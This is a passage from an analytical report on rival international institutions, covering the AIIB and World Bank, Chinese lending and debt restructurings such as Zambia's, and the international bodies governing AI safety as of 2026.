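The drop also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, and it remained when Qian and colleagues added AIIB projects to the World Bank's total, so AIIB loans were not simply replacing World Bank loans. The researchers suggest that the founders either felt able to avoid the World Bank's advice and paperwork because they expected to have an alternative, or were signalling a demand for reform. Both are possible, but something else that happened to these countries around 2016 could produce the same pattern. The support for the researchers' explanation comes partly from three interviews.

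The difference in speed between the two banks may have mattered. The AIIB took about seven months on average to take a project from idea to approval, while the World Bank took more than two years to get from idea to first payment. These figures overstate the gap, because payment comes after approval, but borrowers had long complained about delays.

The 2023 study found little sign that the United States had contributed to the drop by using its influence over the World Bank to punish founders. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) analyzed American votes on the World Bank's board and found that the United States became more likely to oppose or abstain on founders' projects only when the founders were close to it. The board approved the projects anyway. Meanwhile, World Bank staff were trying to win projects back.

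There is fairly good evidence of a short-run loss but weak evidence of a lasting one. The pandemic disrupted lending in 2020, which makes it hard to tell whether the effect had ended.

### Did the World Bank become more lenient?

In their 2025 study, Qian and colleagues ask what the World Bank did to keep these borrowers. The founders mattered a great deal to it because those that borrowed from it produced 82% of its borrowers' combined GDP. But any obvious favour, such as larger loans or weaker conditions, might have encouraged other countries to demand the same. Qian and colleagues argue that generous project evaluations were a less obvious way to please the founders.

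World Bank staff rate every finished project on a six-point scale. The Bank's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Group, then reviews the ratings. It checks most of them from documents and visits a minority of the projects.

The study covers 3,192 projects in 138 countries, evaluated between 2007 and 2020. From 2016, staff rated founders' projects about 0.11 points higher than the authors would otherwise expect. This difference is small and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The estimates for whether a project reached "satisfactory" were weaker still.

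The effect was larger, at about 0.2 points, for projects financed by the World Bank's fund for poor countries, which allocates money partly by past performance, so a better rating can bring a government more money. The effect was also clearer in ratings of the borrower's performance than in ratings of the World Bank's. Countries that joined the AIIB later did not get higher ratings.

The watchdog normally lowered the rating in about half of its field visits, but for founders after 2016, the chance of a lower rating fell by an estimated 37 to 39 percentage points. Only 348 projects in 82 countries had such visits, however, and the watchdog did not choose them at random. The much larger group of document reviews showed no difference.

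Two of the three World Bank economists interviewed for the study found political influence on ratings plausible, and one said competition from the AIIB put staff under pressure to relax standards. The third knew of no such case. The founders may also have become better at running projects, which would raise their ratings without favouritism.

The concentration in poor countries also counts slightly against the theory. The World Bank depends on interest from its regular loans, many of which go to large borrowers such as India and Indonesia. If the Bank were protecting its business, one would expect higher ratings there too. The study found no clear effect on those loans, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

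If this finding is correct, the World Bank kept borrowers partly by weakening its own checks. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl expected the AIIB to reduce the Bank's accountability, and this is the closest thing to evidence for their view. It is suggestive, but I don't think it settles the matter.

### China's own loans and World Bank conditions

China's direct lending to other governments and their companies is much larger than the AIIB's, and China does not share control of it with other members. *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* (Maroof, 2020) charts this lending rising from about $0.5 billion in 2000 to a peak of around $70 billion in 2009. The 2009 figure roughly equals everything the AIIB financed in its first decade, although half of that year's lending went to Russian oil companies.

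The terms differ too. China generally does not ask borrowers for policy reforms, but it often requires them to hire Chinese firms or pledge natural resources as security. After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered to help with rebuilding if the government opened its markets and disclosed more about its finances. Angola instead took a $2 billion loan from China, backed by oil and repayable over 17 years.

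Hernandez (2015), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, asked whether such offers led the World Bank to demand less. The study covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, though its data on Chinese aid start in 2000. It compares the aid each country received from China in one year with the average number of conditions on its World Bank loans the next. When Chinese aid was about 2.7 times as large (one unit on the study's logarithmic scale), World Bank loans had 16% fewer conditions.

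The Chinese aid figures come from media reports, and the result for China alone disappears under a different choice of control variables. Counting conditions also treats a minor reporting duty and a major privatisation as equal. The abstract of the published version, Hernandez (2017), describes the effect as 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This is probably a mistake, because a ten-point increase would then remove about four-fifths of all conditions.

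Even the 16% may be much too high. Hernandez's tables report changes in the number of conditions, but the formula used to convert them to percentages is meant for a different kind of estimate. Without that conversion, the result is about 0.17 fewer conditions per loan, whereas loans most commonly had between ten and twenty. The formula also implies that French aid more than tripled the number of conditions, which is hard to believe.

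Maroof could not replicate the study exactly. With newer data, an increase in Chinese aid of the same size was still associated with fewer binding conditions in Africa, but only about 0.06 fewer per loan. Maroof found no significant relationship across 132 countries worldwide.

The World Bank was also reducing its conditions for all borrowers. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) found that the subjects of the Bank's conditions depended far more on the year of a loan than on the borrower, which counts against the idea that the Bank made special offers to China's clients. The Bank might have relaxed its demands on all borrowers because of China, but a comparison between borrowers would not detect that.

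Studies of World Bank lending also suggest modest effects. Qian and colleagues report that Humphrey and Michaelowa (2019) found Chinese aid had not been a "game changer" for World Bank lending in Africa, and that Zeitz (2021) found countries receiving more Chinese aid got a larger share of infrastructure-heavy projects from the World Bank. The World Bank seems to have moved towards the work China was doing, whereas the AIIB's founders took fewer infrastructure-heavy projects from the World Bank. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different lenders and different groups of countries.

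### Are the AIIB's safeguards real?

Safeguards are the rules a development bank uses to protect people and the environment from its projects. On paper, the AIIB largely adopted the older banks' safeguards. It recruited staff from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank to write its own rules and took much of the wording from the World Bank. In 2016 the German parliament's research service compared the AIIB's safeguards with the World Bank's and found similar protection in a number of areas, although the World Bank formally had three times as many standards.

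That comparison looked only at the texts. The campaign group urgewald, which opposes harmful projects and is not a neutral observer, argues that the AIIB's rules leave too much to borrowers and contain too many exceptions. The World Bank was also loosening its standards when the AIIB wrote the first version of its rules, so a close match is less reassuring.

International rules on indigenous peoples call for their free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect them, but the AIIB requires only consultation. Until 2021, the AIIB had no binding deadline for publishing environmental assessments. It now publishes them 60 days before approving the riskiest projects, compared with 120 days for government projects at the Asian Development Bank.

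The critics' strongest evidence is the complaints system, which has accepted no complaints in ten years. People affected by projects have filed two. The bank rejected one, about a metro line in Mumbai, because one person had filed it and the rules require at least two. It rejected the other, about a gas-fired power plant at Bhola in Bangladesh, because residents who had been meeting the project's managers for three years had supposedly not tried hard enough to settle the matter with them.

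The AIIB later withdrew its direct loan to the Bhola plant, but then put money into investment vehicles that held stakes in the plant or its owner. Its complaints system did not cover those investments, which shows how a bank can keep a rule and still avoid its effect.

Co-financing partly explains the empty record. The AIIB excludes co-financed projects from its complaints system, and about 40% of its projects have been ineligible in recent years, mostly for this reason. People affected by AIIB-backed projects have filed at least 34 complaints with other banks. They can often complain elsewhere, then, but only because an incumbent bank is involved. As the AIIB finances more projects alone, its own system will matter more.

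Critics also point to Beijing's influence. China nominates the president, and its officials have repeatedly urged the bank to align its work with the Belt and Road Initiative. In 2018 Jin compared the bank and the initiative to the two engines of an aeroplane. Jin replies that large shareholders influence every development bank, and that the United States has traditionally chosen the World Bank's president.

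The AIIB has made large loans to India, and Qian and colleagues cite research by Kaya, Kilby and Kay which found that the bank favours countries with weaker economic ties to China. Its lending record therefore does not show that it simply rewards China's friends. China may be using the bank to gain influence where it has little, whereas it can finance its existing partners with its own loans.

Both readings of the AIIB are partly right. It adopted the incumbents' rules closely enough for European governments to stay and for the World Bank to share projects with it, but it enforces them weakly. An outside review that the bank commissioned found many of the same barriers, and in 2025 the bank was then revising its complaints policy. Zhu reports that it had still not registered any complaints as of March 2026.

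## What did the split do to coordination in debt crises?

The AIIB and the World Bank can share a project because both expect to get their money back. But when a government can't repay, its lenders have to agree on who will lose how much, and each does better if the others give up more. The split that mattered here is older than the AIIB. China became the largest government lender to many poor countries without joining the Paris Club, the group in which other governments had long settled these losses together.

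### How the Paris Club worked

The Paris Club is a group of 22 mostly Western creditor governments, with a secretariat in the French Treasury. Its agreements have covered $616 billion of debt since 1956, according to its *Roles and missions*. It has no legal status and runs on principles its members have agreed. By the Paris Club's own account, members negotiate as a group, decide by consensus and tell one another what the debtor owes them. They deal only with countries that have an IMF programme, and they use the IMF's estimate of the country's financing gap to set the amount of relief.

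The debtor must also seek terms at least as good from its other lenders, a rule called comparability of treatment. Without it, the money one lender gives up can go to another. Suppose a country owes 100 to the club and 100 to an outsider, but can pay only 120. Each could accept 60, but if the outsider insists on its full 100, only 20 is left for the club. Members therefore often include a claw-back clause, which cancels their relief if the debtor gives another lender a better deal. The IMF can also keep lending while the country withholds payment from a holdout, provided the country keeps negotiating in good faith.

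The club compares deals on three measures: the fall in the debt's present value (what the future payments are worth today), the extra time to repay, and the payments saved during the IMF programme. Suppose two lenders are each owed $100 in a year. The first keeps its claim to the full $100 but postpones it for 12 years without interest, which cuts the claim's present value by 44% at the 5% annual discount rate the club uses for poor countries. The second writes off $44 and collects $56 next year. Both give up the same present value, but the country has to pay the second lender $56 during the IMF programme. The club weighs the three measures together, with no fixed formula.

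### A large lender outside the club

At the end of 2022, Zambia owed other governments about $6.3 billion, including $4.1 billion to China and less than $1.5 billion to Paris Club members. These figures come from *Zambia*, a case study by Grigorian and Bhayana (2024, updated in 2026). A deal among club members alone would have covered less than a quarter of this debt, and members had little reason to grant relief if the savings might go to Chinese banks.

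Other creditors also could not see what China was owed. When Zambia sought IMF help in 2010, China at first declined to disclose its claims and stopped Zambia from showing the loan terms to other lenders. Anna Gelpern and colleagues examined 100 Chinese loan contracts in *How China Lends* (2021) and found that nearly three quarters committed the borrower to keep the debt out of the Paris Club or similar collective talks. Some also required the borrower to keep money in an account that the lender could seize, so other creditors couldn't tell how much of the country's income was available to them. Private lenders use opaque collateral too, so China's membership of the Paris Club would not have removed the problem entirely.

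In November 2020 the G20 finance ministers endorsed a remedy, the *Common Framework for Debt Treatments beyond the DSSI*. (The DSSI was a pause on poor countries' debt payments during the pandemic.) The framework extended most of the Paris Club's method to China, India, Saudi Arabia and other lenders without making them join the club. A debtor applies, all its government creditors negotiate jointly, and they record the main terms in a non-binding memorandum. Each government then signs its own agreement with the debtor. The debtor must seek comparable terms from its other creditors.

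The framework set no deadlines. It also did not specify which state-owned banks counted as government lenders or how to weigh the three measures of relief against one another.

### Zambia, from default to settlement

Zambia missed a $42.5 million payment on a Eurobond (here, a dollar bond issued to foreign investors) the same month the G20 endorsed the framework.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step | Main source of delay |
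|---|---|---|---|
| Default | November 2020 | | |
| Application to the Common Framework | 1 February 2021 | Under 3 months | |
| IMF staff agree a programme | 3 December 2021 | 10 months | IMF talks and a change of government |
| Official creditors form a committee | 16 June 2022 | 6 months | Divided forum |
| IMF board approves the loan | 31 August 2022 | 2 months | |
| Official creditors agree terms | 22 June 2023 | 10 months | Domestic debt and classification of loans |
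| Acceptable deal with bondholders | 25 March 2024 | 9 months | Comparability of treatment |
| Bond exchange closes | 28 May 2024 | 2 months | |

The clearest harm from the split was the delay in forming a creditor committee. The Paris Club already had members, a secretariat and working habits, while the Common Framework had to assemble a committee of 16 governments for Zambia, co-chaired by China and France. Once formed, the committee took only a month to promise enough debt relief for the IMF to lend. Grigorian and Bhayana also blame the IMF's own procedures for part of the 18 months between Zambia's application and its loan.

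The next ten months are harder to attribute. Foreign investors held $3.2 billion of Zambia's domestic debt at the end of 2021, almost as much as its outstanding Eurobonds. Zambia wanted to spare all domestic debt because its banks held so much of it. But payments to the foreign holders would have used up about half the cash available for external creditors from 2022 to 2026. China insisted on including these holdings, and Eurobond investors also asked for this, though less loudly. Meanwhile, some foreign holders sold their holdings, which put pressure on the currency.

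China lost that argument, though it had a reasonable case. Grigorian and Bhayana estimate that a 30% cut to the foreign-held part would have saved about $1 billion without harming Zambian banks, and they reject the view that China was merely obstructing. Some of the delay occurred because a creditor with different interests raised a real problem. A more like-minded club might have settled faster by ignoring it.

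The negotiators also moved $1.7 billion of Chinese loans from the official category to the commercial one, which left that debt for later talks. The official creditors' deal covered $6.3 billion. It cut the debt's present value by nearly 40%, extended repayment by more than 12 years on average and set interest at 1% for the first 14 years. Zambia would pay these governments about $750 million over the following decade, instead of the almost $6 billion required by the original contracts.

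In October 2023 Zambia reached a deal with its bondholders, but the official committee rejected it. The bondholders then revised their offer. By their own figures, it compared with the official deal as follows.

| Measure, if the economy performed as expected | Official creditors | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in present value | 39% | 41% |
| Cut in face value | None | 16% |
| Extra time to repay | 12 years | 8 years |
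| Contribution to financing the IMF programme | 95% | 80% |

The IMF thought the revised offer fitted its programme, but the committee rejected that one too. Its members could not agree on how much more the bondholders should give up. The two sides did not settle until March 2024, and the bondholders then wrote off about $840 million.

A late veto was always possible because the framework copied the Paris Club's practice of having governments settle first and then judge everyone else's offer. The club's rule was already vague, and a committee without China might also have objected to early payments to bondholders. China's absence from the club is therefore not a good explanation for most of this delay, though disagreement within the mixed committee probably made it worse.

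In all, the process took about 42 months. If the divided forum caused the wait for a committee and half of the argument over official terms, it delayed Zambia by a little under a year. This estimate is rough because nobody can observe how the Paris Club alone would have handled a country that owed most of its official debt to China.

### Did later cases go faster?

Dates in the Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable's *6th Cochairs Progress Report* (2026) suggest that governments learned from the early cases. The time from an IMF staff agreement to a deal with official creditors was about 21 months in Chad, 19 in Zambia, 13 in Ghana and 10 in Ethiopia. Chad's case also involved a long dispute with Glencore, a private commodity trader that had lent against the country's oil, so its delay is weak evidence about divisions between governments.

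Ethiopia's figure looks better than it should, because the country applied in early 2021 but had no IMF staff agreement until May 2024, after a civil war and a default. Its bondholders and official creditors then had much the same dispute as Zambia's. The official creditors rejected a deal in January 2026 because it failed the comparability requirement, and talks collapsed again in May. Their committee accepted a new version in August, but *Creditors Back Ethiopia’s Plan to Restructure Eurobond Debt* (CNBC Africa, 2026) reports its concern that an option to buy future bonds might favour private investors.

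On 25 November Ethiopia formally offered investors $880 million of new bonds to replace the $1 billion in default. Investors have until 11 December to accept, and Ethiopia plans to settle on 18 December, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026).

Ghana had less than 5% of its debt left to restructure by April 2026. Zambia also had only a few commercial lenders left, including the African Export-Import Bank, which claims the same exemption from losses as the World Bank. In June, Zambia used an African Development Bank loan to help buy back a $1.36 billion Eurobond (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group Backs Zambia's Global Landmark Debt-for-Development Swap*, 2026).

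Six of the 16 governments on Zambia's committee still have not signed their individual agreements, according to the table in the Paris Club's *Zambia Debt treatment*. China signed in April 2025, before Britain and Japan. The United States, Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark are among those that have yet to sign, so delays in signing are evidently not limited to China.

### Emergency cash

A country running out of dollars may need a loan within weeks, long before its creditors can agree on debt relief. The IMF is the established lender in such cases, and governments dissatisfied with it have built two large alternatives.

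Japan proposed an Asian monetary fund during the region's 1997 financial crisis, but the United States and the IMF opposed it. In 2000 the Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea instead created the Chiang Mai Initiative, a set of promises to lend one another foreign currency. It is now a $240 billion pool. Members can borrow up to 40% of their limit without an IMF programme, which for Thailand is about $9 billion of a possible $23 billion. To borrow the rest, they need an IMF programme. This requirement lets neighbours avoid imposing painful conditions on each other, but it also keeps the IMF in charge of any large rescue.

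No member is known to have drawn on the pool. When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it used a $30 billion credit line from the US Federal Reserve rather than the Chiang Mai arrangements.

The BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement, which the five founders of the New Development Bank signed in 2014, has a similar design. Its members pledged $100 billion, including $41 billion from China, but each can borrow only 30% of its limit without an IMF programme. South Africa could borrow $3 billion without a programme and up to $10 billion with one. No member is known to have drawn on this arrangement either. Both arrangements are formally parallel institutions, but they give members only a small alternative to the IMF.

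Sebastian Horn, Bradley Parks, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch measured China's own emergency lending in *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (2023). China does not publish a full list of these loans, so they compiled one from borrowers' central-bank accounts, loan documents and other public records. They counted 128 rescue operations worth $240 billion in 22 countries between 2000 and 2021. About $170 billion came through swap lines, in which China's central bank lends its currency to another central bank, and the other $70 billion came from state-owned banks and companies.

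The total includes short-term loans that China renewed repeatedly, so it overstates the amount of new money. It may also leave out loans with no public record. Interest was typically around 5%, compared with about 2% on an ordinary IMF rescue loan. Most of the money went to middle-income countries, where Chinese banks had the most to lose from a default.

This lending can help a country keep making its payments, but it can also delay a restructuring and make the country's finances harder to assess. A central bank may count borrowed Chinese currency in its gross reserves, so other creditors may overestimate how much it can spend. The formal pools have rules but remain unused, and the lending that does happen is bilateral and partly hidden.

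### What creditors try to settle in advance

Zambia's creditors spent much of the crisis deciding who should take part in the negotiations, which debts to include, what counted as a fair contribution and when each side had to respond. They could have settled these questions beforehand. The most general lesson of these cases is probably that it helps to do so, though the evidence comes from only four countries and from crises that lasted years. Preparation would not have removed the conflict over money or prevented the war in Ethiopia. An AI incident might leave governments only hours to act, which makes prior agreement more valuable but also makes debt a loose comparison.

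The IMF, the World Bank and the G20 presidency set up the Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable in 2023 to do some of this preparation. It brings together borrowers, private investors, Paris Club members and newer lenders such as China. Participants work out common interpretations, which the organisers collect in a playbook for governments struggling with debt. The roundtable doesn't negotiate individual cases.

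Some of the results directly address problems Zambia faced. Debtors can now publish the three measures of official relief as soon as they have a deal in principle, so that bondholders know what they have to match. Participants also agreed that a debtor should normally expect to have all its agreements with individual governments within a year of the memorandum. In July 2026 the Paris Club began publishing tables of who has signed.

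Participants mostly exchanged information about how they classify debt. China explained that it treats all commercial loans backed by Sinosure, its state export-credit insurer, as commercial debt. Rich countries' agencies treat the part they guarantee as official debt. The two sides still classify these loans differently, but a debtor can now plan for that.

Agreement on data has been harder to reach. In October 2025 there was still no full consensus on asking every G20 creditor to check its loan records against the borrower's, according to the Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable's *Cochairs Progress Report* (2025). By April 2026 the roundtable was recommending that they all do so. Meanwhile, China has called for stricter enforcement of comparable treatment, even though it stayed outside the Paris Club, which devised the rule, according to Finance News Network's *Paris Club Calls for Urgent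 Debt Framework Reforms*.

The later cases moved faster, but not only because of the roundtable, since the same officials were also gaining practice. Everything the roundtable produces is voluntary. The agreement on publishing the three measures came in April 2026, three months after Ethiopia's official creditors rejected its first bond deal. A debtor may still keep the measures private if that suits its negotiating strategy.

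## Which international bodies deal with AI safety, and who uses which?

Governments worried about advanced AI can already take the subject to a dozen or more international bodies, but hardly any of these can bind their members or check what companies are doing. The field grew quickly. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) used a Council of Europe inventory to count 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, slightly more than the 154 by national authorities.

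The table below covers the main bodies and statements. Many of the 2026 details come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for a Brookings Institution forum.

| Body or statement | Founder | Members | Instrument | Bearing on safety | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Britain, 2023 | 28 governments in 2023; 88 countries and organisations in 2026 | Non-binding declarations | Central at first, less so since | Next summit in Geneva, 2027 |
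| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | One of four themes | Second session due in New York, May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts | Annual reports | Assesses risks, gives no policy advice | First report out |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7, 2023 | G7 governments; companies report voluntarily | Code of conduct and OECD reporting framework | How companies manage risk | New version of the framework since May 2026 |
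| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe, 2024 | States in Europe and beyond | Binding treaty | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature |
| BRICS statement | BRICS leaders, July 2025 | BRICS countries | Non-binding statement | Mostly development and sovereignty | Statement only |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declaration | Its leaders, September 2025 | Nine states, including China and Russia | Non-binding declaration | Brief | Proposals for a cooperation mechanism |
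| Pax Silica | United States, December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Non-binding declaration | Security of supply chains | Further declaration by ten countries, November 2026 |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | United States, June 2026 | 35 countries | Joint statement | Favours growth | Statement only |
| AI for Good Global Commission | A UN agency with Rwanda's president and Salesforce's chief executive, July 2026 | About 44 leaders, officials and executives | Meetings | Slight; concerned with access | First meeting in July |
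| Paris Call | France, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Non-binding declaration | Central | No deadlines |
| The Network | United States, 2024 | Government AI evaluators | Joint technical work | Central | New name since December 2025 |
| WAICO | China, July 2026 | 29 signatories | Founding agreement | Part of a wider development agenda | New organisation in Shanghai |

Only the Council of Europe convention sets binding international rules on AI, and it concerns rights and democracy more than the dangers of frontier models. The bodies most concerned with frontier models rely on voluntary promises. Several other bodies have little to do with safety, but they compete for the same ministers' time and may shape what governments expect from international cooperation on AI.

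### How the summits drifted

The international AI summits began with a focus on safety and have since partly moved away from it. In November 2023, 28 governments, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Seoul hosted the second summit in 2024, Paris the third in February 2025 and New Delhi the fourth in February 2026. The name changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit and then to AI Impact Summit. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* describes the New Delhi declaration as a non-binding agreement about inclusive, human-centred development. Switzerland will host the next summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

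The summits' focus shifted away from safety as each new host chose its own theme, without any government leaving one body for another. Theories of rival institutions mostly don't cover this kind of change, because they are about dissatisfied coalitions that decide to go elsewhere. Membership also widened, which may partly explain the weaker focus on safety, since 88 signatories are harder to unite around a narrow topic than 28. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025, so the change of theme did not keep the support of the leading Western governments either.

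Floridi thinks the declarations are losing their value, much as a currency does when a central bank prints too much of it. His test separates soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that replaces them. The first kind should have four features:

- a review date or expiry date
- an explicit link to a binding instrument, with a timetable
- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting

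By this test, he considers the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi declarations mostly substitutes for rules. Only the OECD's AI principles arguably pass, because the OECD already has a peer-review system.

The test may be too strict, because a declaration can lead to useful company practice without ever leading to a treaty. Floridi accepts that even weaker declarations can spread norms and build expertise. The Paris Call still gives him some support. Its signatories cite the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit as groundwork for their own, so the earlier promises contributed to another non-binding declaration.

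### What the UN added

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a single resolution in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 members could attend and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen through an independent review from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. In its first report, the panel estimated that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs,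 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence.

The UN now has an expert panel that does not give advice and a political body, the Dialogue, that cannot make decisions. This arrangement could still be useful if other forums all start from the panel's findings. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings forum already saw different bodies describing the risks in increasingly similar ways. The panel's mandate runs for three years, while the Dialogue's covers only one more session.

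The consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A new organisation that offers training and equipment is therefore likely to attract governments, whatever it does about safety.

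### How the bodies relate to one another

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic study of the whole field in 2025, coding more than a hundred international AI institutions. An earlier version of the project, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, used a new dataset covering 2015 to 2024 and compared institutions on scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These terms mean roughly how many bodies there are, how much they differ, how closely they crowd together and whether any outranks the rest.

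The 2025 study found no hierarchy among institutions, a concentration of them in Europe and only weak differentiation by function, as summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). Scholars expect the most forum shopping in regime complexes of this kind. But forum shopping requires rules to choose between, and the field has few. A government that objects to a voluntary declaration can decline to sign it, which is easier than looking for a more favourable forum.

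The dataset also ends before Pax Silica, the UN Dialogue and WAICO. Guey and colleagues, who mostly work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to bring the map up to date in June 2026 with a smaller sample of fifteen bodies and instruments. They scored the emphasis that each founding text puts on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

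The EU's AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible. The G7's Hiroshima process scores −1.5, the first AI summit −1, and the UN's Dialogue and panel 0. The BRICS statement and the WAICO proposal both score +2.

The formula may make the field look more polarised than it is, because it puts safety and development at opposite ends of one scale. A body that cares strongly about both scores about the same as one that cares about neither. Even a text with full marks for safety can score +2, since no marks for rights and full marks for everything else would give 3 − 1 = 2. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they have not tested how closely independent coders would agree.

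Bodies that select members by shared values concentrate on rights and safety, while those that admit any state tend to give more room to development and sovereignty. China is outside the G7, the OECD and the Network, so it has not joined most of the forums that do the most technical work on frontier safety. The forums where China and the United States both have seats do less of that work.

### The United States

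The United States was represented at the UN Dialogue by a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Other governments sent more than 60 ministers. President Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports the speech, adds that, according to China's foreign ministry, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Opposing global rules evidently does not have to rule out a direct arrangement with China.

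The United States has been building its own partnerships. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at its second summit in June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Jacob Helberg, the responsible under secretary of state, wanted people to appreciate that there is "no ceiling to technology", according to IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

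Pax Silica's funding is modest so far. Its first call for proposals covers three expected agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The system would begin as a pilot at Panama's ports. Several participants in the Brookings forum doubted that the partnership had much to offer without a public plan.

In November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect AI supply chains and the ports, energy supplies and communications those chains depend on. Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), citing the State Department, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) sets the declaration in the context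 of competition with China.

Founding Pax Silica created a new institution, but it falls short of competitive regime creation on safety because the partnership has no safety rules that could conflict with anyone else's. The 35-country statement comes closer, because a large group of governments publicly endorsed a different priority from the one at Bletchley, though there is no body to carry it out. American officials have said publicly that they want growth, secure supplies and no global regulator, which is unusually direct evidence of motive. Nothing in that evidence suggests that they were looking for a more lenient safety forum.

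The United States can learn a good deal about most frontier models without any international body. The UN panel estimates that the country has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15% for China. The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. An executive order of June 2026 also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release their most capable models. This access and computing power give the United States a strong outside option in bargaining, so it loses little when international talks fail. Other governments lack such an option, which weakens their position when they ask Washington for concessions.

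### China

China works through more forums. At the UN, it has consistently asked for the organisation to have a central role. In September 2025, the leaders of nine states in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a mainly Eurasian grouping that includes China and Russia, endorsed the UN's central role in AI decisions and agreed to coordinate technical standards. A companion text asserts every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* includes translations of both texts.

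Chinese institutions have started to organise work on evaluation in technical bodies. During the ITU's summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. The ITU admits nearly every country and already works on benchmarks. Later that month, China hosted the signing of the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

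China's preference for the UN does not fit the term "forum shopping" well, because shopping requires a choice between forums and China cannot take a question to the G7 or to the Network. Its support for universal bodies partly reflects where it has a seat, although most governments at the UN also share its emphasis on development. The testing initiative might be an early step in regime shifting if China wanted the ITU to set evaluation standards in place of the Network. So far China has only invited others to cooperate, which does not conflict with any existing rule.

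WAICO is clearly a case of creation, and Guey and colleagues call it competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense. Their evidence of motive is official Chinese statements about sovereignty, development and the "intelligence gap" between countries. These show how China wants others to see WAICO, but not necessarily why China created it. Some experts at the Brookings forum thought WAICO was largely about appearances.

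### The European Union, France and Britain

The EU prefers to govern AI by law. Its AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe, wherever they are based, and in 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe convention. At the UN Dialogue, its representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. None of this is forum shopping or shifting, because the EU wrote its own rules first and no earlier treaty governed the convention's subject.

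But the EU's position has been softening. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. It also joined Pax Silica, whose American founders object to much of what the AI Act stands for. Membership is formally compatible with the Act because Pax Silica is about supply chains. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of one from Anthropic. This account comes from an anonymised discussion, so it is weak evidence about any particular government. Still, wanting that reassurance is a plausible reason for a region that depends on American models to join.

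France has tried to gather governments and companies in one place. President Macron invited AI executives to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, then hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Macron's other priorities were better sharing of alerts after serious incidents and more responsibility for developers.

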